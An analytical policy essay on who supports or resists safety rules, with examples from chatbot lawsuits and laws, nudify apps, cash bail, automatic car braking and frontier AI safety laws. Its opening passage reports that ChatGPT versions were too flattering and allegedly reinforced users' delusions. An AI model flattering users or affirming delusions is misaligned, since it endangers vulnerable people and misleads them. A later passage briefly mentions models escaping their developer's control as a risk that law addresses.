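OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the version the company went back to was also too flattering. OpenAI kept it as the default because the company didn't want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. In August, OpenAI released GPT-5, which flattered less and pushed back against delusions. A Stanford team of psychiatrists, working with Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better at spotting mental health problems, but some users thought it was cold.

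In October Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". He told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. This is the best evidence that safer design hurt OpenAI, but it doesn't show how much, and Turley also blamed the strongest competition the company had ever faced.

OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Many of them would presumably have been ill without ChatGPT. Their subscriptions are a tiny part of OpenAI's income, so the company doesn't depend on breakdowns as a body shop depends on crashes. It does depend on ChatGPT having a manner that many people like and that may endanger a few. OpenAI can protect those few cheaply if it can recognise them, and it began searching conversations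 for signs of self-harm. It also let customers choose a friendlier personality, which restored some of the warmth that GPT-5 had lost.

### The lawsuits

By September 2026, families and others had filed at least 75 lawsuits in American courts over harm from chatbots, according to OPB's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026). Character.AI settled several of them in January. On 14 October, eight states sued OpenAI. They allege it engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging, then abused users' trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous advice, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI says its protections for young people are among the best in the industry.

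The states are relying on consumer protection law, which New Mexico used to win $942m from Meta over claims that its platforms were safe for children. The eight states have about eleven times New Mexico's population, so awards of the same size per resident would total roughly $10bn, though courts don't have to scale awards by population. This substantially raises E, the expected legal cost in the resistance formula.

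These lawsuits depend largely on whether the company told the truth about its product. A developer could therefore reduce its legal risk by promising less, without changing the chatbot. The states have also asked the courts to order changes to how ChatGPT works, which would be harder to avoid.

### Who shaped the chatbot laws?

California's legislature passed two chatbot bills in 2025. AB 1064 would have kept companion chatbots away from children unless the bots were safe by design. Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* describes opposition from the state's Chamber of Commerce and the trade groups TechNet, CCIA and Chamber of Progress. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He signed the other, SB 243, but amendments had already narrowed it, delayed its enforcement and removed a requirement for outside audits, according to Daily Journal's *Tech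 groups ask Newsom to veto child chatbot restriction bills*.

Twelve states have companion chatbot laws. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists three as in force and nine as starting in 2027. Most require chatbots to disclose that they are AI, protect minors and respond properly to a crisis.

Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* examined six similar bills in March 2026. All but one exempted chatbots built into another service, which could exempt Google's and Meta's. The bills also limited lawsuits by victims, and several applied their rules for children only if the company knew that a user was a minor. Google had voiced support for three of the bills, and its representative suggested changes to Hawaii's text at a hearing. OPB found that some of the laws enacted in 2026 exempt most of the popular chatbots.

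The lobbying is documented, but its purpose is less clear. The exemptions spare a company compliance costs and lawsuits as well as lost engagement, and Google did not say which of these mattered to it.

The industry group TechNet argued that SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot wrongly included general-purpose models. That objection is reasonable for an assistant that somebody uses only for spreadsheets, but Adam Raine, the Californian teenager whose parents sued OpenAI after his suicide in 2025, had signed up for ChatGPT for help with schoolwork. The Chamber of Progress has a better point about age, since a company can't be sure who is a minor without collecting more data about everybody.

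California took up the subject again in SB 1119, named after Raine. The law limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). According to a California Assembly analysis, a coalition led by the Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless it was amended, and the American Innovators Network said it would burden start-ups disproportionately. In a letter of 28 August, OpenAI (2026) told Newsom that it "strongly supports" the bill. Newsom signed it on 10 September.

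OpenAI already had parental alerts and break reminders, so the law probably costs it less than it costs a smaller rival that must build them. That fits the idea of raising rivals' costs. But OpenAI also faced dozens of lawsuits and may have wanted the law to define its duties, and the time limits will reduce teenagers' use of its products. The letter doesn't show which reason came first.

### App stores and fake nude images

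"Nudify" apps turn an ordinary photograph of a person, usually a woman, into a fake nude. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* identified 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could do this. The analytics firm AppMagic estimated that users had downloaded the apps more than 705 million times and that the apps had earned $117m.

The stores sell the apps, process the payments and run advertisements. They take up to 30% of what users pay, and some of the apps appeared as paid advertisements in Apple's store, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *Investigation finds dozens of AI “nudify” apps*. At 30%, the two stores' commissions would total about $35m, plus any advertising revenue. Some of that money probably came from harmless features, since nudify apps may offer other kinds of editing. Figures for outside advertising networks and card companies are harder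 to find.

For Apple or Google, $35m is less than a hundredth of one percent of a year's revenue. Meta's staff, by contrast, estimated that scams and banned goods brought in a tenth of its income. Protecting the commission therefore can't explain much of the stores' conduct. A likelier explanation is that the women in the pictures were not the stores' customers, and nobody at either company had a strong reason to test what the apps did. Both companies' rules already prohibited these apps, but one such app, DreamFace, was rated suitable for nine-year-olds in Apple's store, Storyboard18 reported.

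After the report came out, Apple removed 24 apps and Google suspended several. A later investigation by the same group found 18 nudify apps in Apple's store and 20 in Google's, with $122m in revenue, according to Rallies' *Apple and Google App Stores Host Nudify Apps with 483M Downloads*. The stores' search suggestions and ads sometimes led users to them. Both revenue figures appear to be running totals, so they don't show how much the apps earned after January.

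An app maker that sells only fake nudes would lose its whole business if its product became safe, so the formula predicts that it will resist fiercely. But it would struggle to find a legislator willing to defend it, so it is more likely to evade enforcement than to lobby.

The EU's ban applies to the makers. Legislators agreed on it in May 2026 after an outcry over sexual images that people had made with Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026). The ban applies from 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) explains that it covers:

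- selling AI systems made to create sexual images without consent or child abuse material,
- selling systems without reasonable measures to prevent this, and
- using systems to create such content.

The second rule applies most widely, because it covers even a general-purpose image generator whose maker never advertised the use. To comply, a developer like Musk's company would have to build filters and lose the customers who came for those pictures. The ban seems aimed mainly at those who build or use the system, which app stores don't, although the EU's separate rules for online platforms may cover them. There is no public sign that Apple or Google lobbied against the ban, and they had little reason to with so little income at stake.

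### Selling the remedy

Some firms sell more when AI fails more. They detect fakes, check identities, correct errors or bring lawsuits. Like the flame-retardant makers, they could gain from a rule that requires their product, even if the harm continues. The table shows what would be bought under several current rules and proposals.

| Rule | Who would sell more | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
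| Labels and machine-readable marks on AI-made images | Marking and detection firms | A labelled fake nude still humiliates the woman in it |
| Age checks for chatbots | Identity-checking firms | Adults talk to the same chatbot |
| Audits of chatbot safety | Auditors | Failures that the audit doesn't test for |
| A right for families to sue | Lawyers | The first injury, though the prospect of paying encourages care |

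The second column is inferred from what each rule requires. There is little public evidence that detection or identity firms have lobbied for any of these rules, though they could well have done so unnoticed.

Labels on AI output became mandatory in the EU on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Detection firms may benefit less than the table suggests, because a cheap label-reading tool could replace their software if every generator marked its output in a standard way. They gain most when many generators ignore the rule.

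Axios reports that technology companies have pushed for age-verification laws. However, the Chamber of Progress, whose members include Google and OpenAI, objected to Hawaii's bill partly because it might force companies to verify users' ages. An age check can protect the income companies earn from adults' engagement. In late 2025 OpenAI planned to verify ages, give teenagers a more restrictive model and let adults have erotic conversations. But some alleged victims are adults, including Jonathan Gavalas, who was 36 and whose family is suing Google over its Gemini chatbot.

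In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) rejects age verification and blanket bans as ineffective ideas borrowed from social media, and prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Ambrose writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. A safeguard built into the model also protects adults.

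Auditors have a new source of work. SB 1119 requires audits and also lets a child or parent sue for harm, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). Another Californian proposal, SB 813, would have private bodies certify AI models and would give certified developers broad protection from injury claims. Material Tech's *Who's Liable for AI Harms* objects that this removes the main incentive to be careful. The certifier would earn a fee and the developer would avoid lawsuits, while injured people would bear their own losses. Audits are much safer when they supplement liability than when they replace it.

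Correcting AI's errors is a less secure business than auditing, as Snyk found when AI developers began offering their own code scanners. A firm that corrects another company's model can't delay the next version, so it has little to gain from resisting it.

Lawyers also profit from AI failures, and the *People-First Chatbot Bill* from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, would give them more work. It would treat chatbots as products and hold their makers responsible for harm, as the law does with a charger that starts a fire. The lawyers' interest is less troubling than the detection firms' because the developer pays the damages when a claim succeeds, which gives it a reason to prevent further harm. When a bank buys software to spot fake voices, the purchase adds nothing to the costs of the company whose model made them.

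## How can a self-interested objection be told from a sound one?

A lawyer who asks Congress to protect the right to sue chatbot companies will earn fees from the lawsuits, but people hurt by a chatbot may still need that right. Two disputes show how to judge such claims. One was about software meant to keep people from staying in jail because they are poor, and the other is about cars that brake by themselves. In this section, safer AI means software that prevents an existing harm, though critics of the jail software said it would cause harm of its own.

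### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1976 the economist Bruce Yandle began reviewing proposed federal regulations for the US Council on Wage and Price Stability. He expected companies to oppose costly rules, but found that some were afraid he would get rid of the rules. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains this using laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because they shut legal competitors for a day. Regulators are content because the laws are easy to administer.

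Yandle thought alliances between bootleggers and Baptists did best where the public had a real concern, as it did about alcohol. So finding a bootlegger in a coalition doesn't show that the Baptists are wrong.

In a small example from the braking rule, Autotalks, which develops technology for cars to signal to one another, asked NHTSA, the federal car safety regulator, in June 2024 to put a transmitter on the car ahead in one of the rule's tests. This would have given carmakers a reason to buy such technology. NHTSA (2024) refused, saying the technology might improve safety but needed much more analysis. Granting the request would have helped Autotalks and might also have helped drivers.

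Motives are hard to read in mixed coalitions because bootleggers and Baptists make the same public arguments. A bootlegger gains nothing by explaining its real reason and can benefit from spreading the Baptist's. R Street acknowledges that some people in an industry sincerely share the advocates' concerns, but adds that the result is the same as if the industry had lobbied alone. That may be true of what the industry gains, but it doesn't settle whether the public gains too.

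### Separate tests for motive and merit

Suppose 300 of 1,000 proposed safety rules have a serious flaw. A firm that would lose money from all 1,000 rules objects to 294 of the flawed ones and 630 of the good ones. A group with no money at stake objects to 180 of the flawed rules and 70 of the good ones.

| Who objects | Objections | Objections that are right |
|---|---|---|
| The firm | 924 | 294 (32%) |
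| The group with no stake | 250 | 180 (72%) |

The firm's objection raises the chance that a rule is flawed only from 30% to 32%. The objection may still be correct, so we should judge it by the evidence the firm offers, not by the fact that the firm objects. The firm's silence is much more informative, because only 6 of the 76 rules it leaves alone are flawed.

Five tests can help, but most of them are better at judging motive than merit.

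| Test | What it mainly tests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Do internal documents match the public argument? | Motive | They rarely come out without a lawsuit or a leak |
| Does the position change when the money changes? | Motive | The evidence may change at the same time, as it did for DuPont |
| Does the objector offer an alternative that would work? | Both | The alternative may work and also protect the objector's income |
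| Do experts with no money at stake agree? | Merit | They may have other commitments |
| Does the objector accept the technology once someone fixes the defect? | Motive | Nobody may ever fix it |

The phone carriers' warning about hackers had some merit even though the carriers sold theft insurance. The flame-retardant campaign was both self-interested and poorly supported, and even its former head doubted the science behind it.

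### California's vote on cash bail

An American who has been arrested can often leave jail before trial by depositing money with the court. People who can't afford the deposit may pay a bail company a fee, typically 10%, to guarantee it. On bail of $20,000 the fee is $2,000, and the defendant doesn't get it back even if prosecutors drop the case.

In 2018, California passed Senate Bill 10 to replace this system with risk assessments that would advise judges, according to KQED. The assessment software estimates how likely a person is to miss trial or be arrested again. LAist's *Prop 25 Fails* explains that low-risk suspects would have gone free, and high-risk suspects would have stayed in jail unless they persuaded a judge to release them. Local court rules would have covered those in between.

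The law would have destroyed the bail companies' business in the state, so they gathered enough signatures to force a referendum. In November 2020, Proposition 25 asked voters whether to keep the law. The North Coast Journal reported that Bob Hertzberg, the legislator who wrote the law, complained that the industry had come along "with millions of dollars" after years of negotiation.

He was right about the millions. The California Secretary of State (2020) recorded $10.2m in contributions to the No side up to 14 October, 97% of it through a committee that the American Bail Association sponsored. But the Yes side had raised $13.4m. So although the industry paid for the referendum, its money can't easily explain why voters rejected the law by 56% to 44%.

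The industry also had unusual allies. California Globe's *Proposition 25 Fails At Polls* (2020) lists a police officers' association, the civil rights organisation NAACP and Human Rights Watch among the opponents. The NAACP's California branch and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Southern California wanted to end cash bail but argued that the software would not filter out racial bias. Other civil rights advocates disagreed. The Advancement Project supported the law because it would free people jailed only for being unable to pay, according to JURIST's *California rejects proposition to end cash bail* (2020).

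### Were the algorithms biased?

EPIC's *California Voters Reject Proposition to Mandate Pretrial Risk Assessment Use* (2020) says research has shown that pretrial risk assessment tools encode bias by race, age, ethnicity and wealth. EPIC, a privacy group, earns nothing from bail, though it campaigns against such tools.

The best-known evidence is a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica of software called COMPAS in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who were not rearrested within two years, the software had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. The software's maker replied that a given score meant the same chance of rearrest for both groups.

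Both can be true at once. Suppose a tool assesses 1,000 people in each of two groups, and police rearrest more people in Group A:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People rearrested | 400 | 280 |
| People the tool rates high-risk | 500 | 200 |
| High-risk people rearrested | 300 (60%) | 120 (60%) |
| High-risk people not rearrested | 200 | 80 |
| Share of all people not rearrested whom the tool had rated high-risk | 33% | 11% |

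A high-risk rating means a 60% chance of rearrest in either group, yet among people who aren't rearrested, those in Group A are three times as likely as those in Group B to be rated high-risk. The tool could equalise both measures if it rated only 167 people in Group A high-risk and police rearrested 100 of them. But it would miss 75% of the people rearrested in Group A, compared with 57% in Group B. When the groups' rearrest rates differ, no imperfect tool can equalise all three measures. Those rates may reflect where the police patrol, so a tool that learns from arrests can repeat the bias of past policing.

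The objection therefore had merit. But the No vote kept cash bail, so the tools should be compared with a system that frees people according to their savings and a judge's impression. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg and colleagues simulated an algorithm's decisions on New York City cases and estimated that it could cut jailing by up to 42% with no increase in crime, while also reducing racial disparities. In Kentucky, which told its judges to consult a risk tool, Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that releases rose only slightly, and the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits. The evidence suggests that a good tool could do better than cash bail, but it doesn't suggest that California's would have.

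### Applying the tests to the bail companies

The bail companies' objection to the software is easiest to understand from what they stood to lose, which was clear without internal documents. EPIC notes that parts of California already used risk tools, and that these could coexist with cash bail. After the vote, those places could keep both. A perfectly unbiased tool that replaced cash bail would have answered the ACLU's objection but still ruined the bail companies.

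The opponents also wanted different alternatives. According to Local News Matters, the bail industry and law enforcement groups argued that California should reform the existing system, which would have kept the industry in business. The civil rights groups wanted to end cash bail without the algorithm. Illinois did roughly that in 2023, when it abolished cash bail without requiring courts to use a risk tool, with the support of the ACLU's Illinois branch. Illinois had banned commercial bail bonds in 1963, so it had no bail companies to fight the law.

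The bail companies therefore had a poor motive, but the argument they borrowed was partly right. Supporters could have answered it by removing the mandatory software from the law, which would have kept the civil rights groups' support and left the companies to defend cash bail itself. Judges would then have decided without the tool, with whatever biases they already had.

### The automatic braking rule

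In 2021 Congress told the transport department to require automatic emergency braking in new cars. The rule came in May 2024. Its main requirements are that a car must:

- avoid hitting a vehicle ahead in track tests at up to 62 mph,
- avoid hitting a dummy pedestrian in tests in daylight and darkness,
- brake for an imminent crash at up to 90 mph if a vehicle is ahead, or 45 mph if a pedestrian is, and
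- pass two tests for braking when there is nothing to hit.

Large manufacturers had until September 2029 to comply, and small ones had another year.

NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) estimates that the rule would save at least 362 lives and prevent or lessen 24,321 injuries a year. It puts the cost at $354m a year, or about $23 a car if Americans buy 15.5 million new cars, and the benefits at $6.2bn to $7.6bn, depending on the discount rate.

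The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, whose members include General Motors, Toyota and Volkswagen, asked NHTSA to reconsider its automatic emergency braking rule, then sued in January 2025. It called the rule "practically impossible with available technology", according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Administration Reviewing US Automatic Emergency Braking Rule*.

Lost parts sales are a weak explanation for the lawsuit, though carmakers do lose some income from replacement bumpers and doors when cars crash less. In 2016, 20 manufacturers promised to fit automatic braking to nearly all their cars, and IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that they have now met the last target, for heavier vehicles. IIHS has estimated that such systems halve rear-end crashes. A company protecting its parts sales would have resisted that first large cut in crashes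 more than later improvements.

The promise was also easy to keep. A system could qualify by slowing the car by 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, but most serious crashes happen at higher speeds. The manufacturers' record therefore fits a simpler explanation, that they accept braking systems they can easily build and oppose a standard that is expensive to meet. They may also fear recalls. The Alliance complained that NHTSA planned to treat braking for no reason as a safety defect, which the manufacturer would have to fix at its own expense.

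### Were the carmakers right?

The Alliance's objection on cost is probably not sound. It said its members would pay between $200 and $4,200 more per car, but NHTSA replied that these figures included laser sensors and displays projected onto the windscreen, which the rule doesn't require. At 15.5 million cars a year, the rule would still break even at about $400 a car on the lower estimate of its benefits. The Alliance would need to show that the average cost is higher than that, and its range doesn't, because it starts at $200.

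On feasibility, the carmakers had a better case. In NHTSA's 2023 tests, even the best car hit the vehicle ahead in three of the five tests in which that vehicle was slowing down, though at no more than about 3 mph. NHTSA answered that the car cost less than the average new car and had not been designed to meet the rule, and that the law lets the agency set standards that force companies to improve their technology. IIHS had also found rapid progress. In its tests, 10% of 2023 models avoided a stationary car in every run at 43.5 mph, compared with 56% of 2024 models. Consumer Reports, which has no income from crash parts to protect, agreed in *Auto industry group sues to stop lifesaving automatic emergency braking rule* that the standard was feasible.

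The Alliance was right about one test, in which a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked car. It calculated that, at the extremes of the permitted positions, a narrow car would have only 0.15 seconds to spot the pedestrian and start braking. NHTSA checked the calculation, confirmed the problem and moved the parked car further away. The change improved the rule, whatever the Alliance's reasons for wanting a weaker one.

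A claim from Glickenhaus, a much smaller manufacturer that makes about 30 affected cars a year, failed the same kind of check. The company said that automatic braking would stall any car with a manual gearbox, but NHTSA pointed out that Honda, Ford and Nissan already sold manual cars with automatic braking.

### Would their alternatives have worked?

The carmakers offered alternatives detailed enough for NHTSA to test, which counts in their favour. Toyota and Volkswagen wanted the rule to allow contact at up to 6 mph. They and the Alliance feared that a car required to avoid all contact would brake too early and too often, and that the car behind would hit it.

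NHTSA calculated that tolerating such contact with pedestrians would mean about 2,200 more minor injuries, 31 more moderate ones, three more serious ones and one more death a year. That would reduce the rule's benefits to pedestrians by only 4.9%. But the carmakers gave no figures to show that it would reduce needless braking, which was their reason for requesting the change.

Another suggestion was to let a car pass if it avoided contact in five runs out of seven. The rule doesn't limit the number of runs, and the Alliance feared that testers could keep going until a car failed. A car that avoids contact 98% of the time has only a 36% chance of completing 50 runs without a failure. But a car that hits the dummy one time in five would pass the five-in-seven test 85% of the time. The carmakers' complaint about unlimited testing was fair, but this remedy was too lenient. A fixed number of runs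 with a higher pass mark would have addressed both concerns.

### A two-year delay

The lawsuit has been on hold since February 2025, after the new administration asked for time to review the rule (Harris, Cheatum and Brown 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline to September 2031. The 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA issues a final rule, and the public has 60 days after publication to comment on the proposal, although the title of NHTSA's announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes the change sound settled.

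NHTSA now says that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected", citing early tests in which 2025 models struggled at high speed and in poor light. This claim is consistent with the IIHS results, which came from a slower test, but it also suits an administration that wants lighter regulation. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), an economist's account of working in government, finds that different moral arguments win under different administrations. In 2024 NHTSA stressed the deaths it could prevent, and in 2026 it stressed systems that drivers can trust. Publishing the full 2025 results would let outsiders judge whether the cars' performance justifies the change.

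Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary. The group includes insurers, who gain when claims fall faster than premiums, so its objection needs checking too. The group notes that NHTSA is hurrying driverless cars onto the road even though they also rely on automatic braking. The comparison is imperfect, because a driverless car can carry far more expensive sensors than a family car.

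If each year's new cars would save 362 lives over their time on the road, a two-year delay could lead to up to about 720 more deaths. The real number should be lower, because some cars will meet the standard early. It would be lower still if the extra time prevented enough needless braking, but nobody has measured how often the rule would cause such braking.

The delay will also make the carmakers' motive easier to judge. If their objection was mainly about time, they should drop the lawsuit once the 2031 deadline is final. If they keep fighting after several ordinary models have passed every test, they can no longer credibly claim that passing is impossible.

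## Who is likely to support or oppose safety standards for AI developers?

In this section, safer AI means AI that itself causes fewer harms. Carmakers accepted automatic braking while the standard was easy to meet and sued when it became demanding. AI developers are dividing in a similar way over state laws meant to prevent catastrophes. Hardly any firm earns money from an AI catastrophe, so firms' financial stakes in these laws are mostly the cost of complying, the risk of lawsuits, and the fees that other firms can earn by checking, insuring or suing developers.

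### What the state laws require

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, New York enacted the RAISE Act that December, and Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. All three laws require developers of the most capable models to publish a safety framework explaining how they manage severe risks, and to report serious incidents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The main differences, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), are that only Illinois requires a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028, and only New York's law lacks whistleblower protections.

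SB 315 is about disasters in which a model contributes to mass casualties or property damage, such as by helping someone build a weapon, attacking on its own or escaping its developer's control. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out that the bill's audit is modest. The auditor checks whether a company follows its own published framework, not whether the framework is good enough or the model safe. The requirement covers developers that earned more than $500m in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

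Particle News' *Illinois passes SB315 requiring annual third-party audits for frontier AI* reports that the state's attorney general can seek up to $3m per violation and that private citizens can't sue under the law. A $3m fine is less than 0.6% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to need an audit.

### How the opposition split

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have exposed developers to liability if their models caused a mass-casualty event or $500m in damage. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations*, described "fierce and nearly uniform opposition" from the industry. Lovely argued that companies opposed the bill because none of them wants more liability, whereas a licensing scheme might favour established companies.

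Anthropic came closest to backing the bill. It offered support in return for amendments and got most of them, including a limit on the state's power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred. The legislature did not adopt Anthropic's request to make auditors optional. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill.

By 2026 two of the largest developers had changed sides on state regulation. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed SB 315, which passed by 110 votes to 0 and 52 to 5, according to the law firm Akerman. The trade groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, arguing that an audit requirement was premature because there were no certified auditors, agreed methods or settled safety standards.

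Companies have until 2028 to prepare, and checking whether a company did what it promised requires much less agreement than judging whether its model is safe. OpenAI endorsed a law that its own trade group, the Chamber of Progress, fought.

The absence of new liability probably helped to change the developers' minds. WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill* reports that OpenAI had earlier supported a different Illinois bill that would have let developers avoid liability for catastrophic harm. OpenAI's Chris Lehane later called that blanket support an oversight and said the company had never supported the shield. Other things had also changed since 2024, and Anthropic cites the flaws its Mythos model found as a reason for stronger rules.

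Less visible resistance worked better than the public campaign against SB 315. New York's legislature had also passed an audit requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiation that, according to the NYU centre, industry heavily influenced. In Colorado, Elon Musk's company xAI sued over a 2024 law against discrimination by algorithms, and the federal government joined the suit. Colorado repealed the law before it took effect and replaced it with a narrower one, according to Akerman.

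### What the campaign money bought

Two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited money on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, fought over AI in 2026. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of them, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25m each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25m.

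Public First wants stronger safeguards. Its nonprofit arm received $40m from Anthropic (2026), which barred the use of its gifts to influence elections. Other donors therefore had to fund Public First's campaign advertising, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1m.

Super PACs that wanted light regulation spent less than those that wanted safeguards. In *The AI Factions*, Gage (2026) counts $27.9m spent for light regulation and $44.4m for safeguards. Another tracker puts the total at $79m. In February, Leading the Future planned to spend $125m during the year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026), but it finished with just over $20m in the bank. Some of the planned money evidently never arrived, and Gage's count may leave out running costs and general advertising.

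The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent $8.1m against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15m supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of what voters thought of the law.

The networks then mostly avoided close races. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future and an allied group spent $4.8m on the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, but she lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". Leading the Future's candidates also lost close House races in Montana and North Carolina. In Florida, it backed the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, who beat a Republican whom Public First had spent $857,426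 supporting.

Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so it is hard to separate the effect of campaign spending from the national swing. The Democrats Public First backed won and most of the Republicans it backed lost, as would happen in a Democratic wave without any advertising. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local measures, but someone who objects to a data centre near their home may have no opinion about audits of AI developers.

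Meta had already taken back $25m of the $65m it had put into politics, and Brockman had reportedly cancelled a planned $25m donation, according to *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026). In October OpenAI's Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Johnson and Kimelman (2026) found in *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* that technology interests supplied at least 20% of contributions to outside groups spending on California's legislative races. State races are cheaper than Senate races, and the AI laws have passed in the states.

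### Forecasts by group

A strong forecast is based on a position the group has already taken on AI rules and an earlier case in which firms in a similar situation behaved the same way. A weak forecast lacks clear evidence of one of these. A speculative forecast is based on the group's incentives and a loose comparison.

| Group | If | Then expect | Confidence | Past episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
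| Frontier developers | A law mostly requires what they already do | Endorsement by some, with the rest leaving objections to trade groups | Strong | Carmakers' braking promise of 2016 |
| Frontier developers | A law adds liability or lets officials block a release | Opposition from most, with Anthropic the likeliest exception | Strong | Carmakers' lawsuit over the 2024 braking rule |
| Small developers | Size thresholds remain | Silence from most | Weak | Body shops and self-driving cars |
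| Open-model developers | They must answer for what others do with their models | Claims that they can't comply | Speculative | Glickenhaus and manual gearboxes |
| Investors | States keep passing their own laws | More campaigning for a national law that overrides them | Strong | Robotaxi companies since 2017 |
| Business customers | They have to pay for a model's errors | Demands that developers share the cost | Weak | British banks and Meta |
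| Auditors | A law requires audits | Support, and requests for strict entry qualifications | Weak | Flame-retardant makers |
| Insurers | Courts make companies pay for AI's harms | Support for testing and incident reports | Weak | Car insurers and air bags |
| Security firms | A law restricts who may use the strongest models | Support, if established vendors qualify | Speculative | Symantec's certificates in 2006 |
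| Injury lawyers | A national law would override state injury claims | Opposition until the claims are safe | Strong | The 2018 self-driving bill |
| Unions | A bill protects jobs as well as safety | Support | Weak | The 2026 truck framework |

### Why large developers differ

Anthropic asks for more than any of the three laws requires, including independent evaluation, civil penalties and, ultimately, a government power to slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. It has a commercial interest in regulation, since it already publishes a framework and a law would impose similar costs on less careful rivals. But a power to block releases could also stop Anthropic's own models, so a company that only wanted to burden its rivals would be unlikely to propose it. We will know more about how firm Anthropic's support is when a bill containing such a power gets close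 to passing, because in 2024 it worked to narrow the penalties in a bill that was about to pass.

OpenAI endorsed SB 315 while its president, Greg Brockman, was one of the largest donors to a network that wants federal law to override state laws like it. The Brockmans gave their own money, so the donation isn't proof of the company's position, but a legislator could reasonably wonder whether OpenAI supports such laws.

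Google and Meta did not join in endorsing SB 315. Both have spent money to influence state politics, and the trade groups argued against the audits, much as CTIA argued on behalf of phone carriers. When a trade group opposes a rule, a company can avoid both the cost of complying and the embarrassment of having opposed the rule itself.

All of these firms like voluntary promises because the promises require little of them. In September the heads of leading technology companies, including Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, signed a White House accord on AI safeguards that asks companies to police themselves. President Trump called it "morally binding". Companies can point to the accord when someone proposes a law, as the phone industry can with its database of stolen handsets.

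### Do the rules favour large developers?

Leading the Future's backers argue that regulation protects established companies. This argument deserves an answer, even though the president of an established company helped fund the group. Salop and Scheffman showed that a safety rule can raise costs more for small companies than for their larger rivals. Campaigners who sincerely support such a rule can help pass it alongside companies that profit from it, in what is called a "Bootleggers and Baptists" coalition.

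Size thresholds are the main reply to the argument that safety rules protect the largest developers from start-ups. Suppose a yearly audit costs $2m. That is 4% of revenue for a start-up that earns $50m, but the Illinois law doesn't require such a company to buy one. A developer that has just passed $500m would pay 0.4% of its revenue, and one that earns $20 billion would pay 0.01%. The relative cost is therefore highest for mid-sized developers just over the threshold, and even for them it is small.

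The politics of audits are also evidence against the simple capture story. If large developers had wanted audits to keep out rivals, their trade groups would have had no reason to oppose audits in Illinois, and New York's audit requirement would probably have survived.

Revenue is a poor measure of danger, because a small company could train a model that helps someone make a weapon. Lowering the revenue threshold would cover that company but would also bring back the problem for start-ups. It might be better to apply the incident-reporting duty widely and require audits only of the largest companies.

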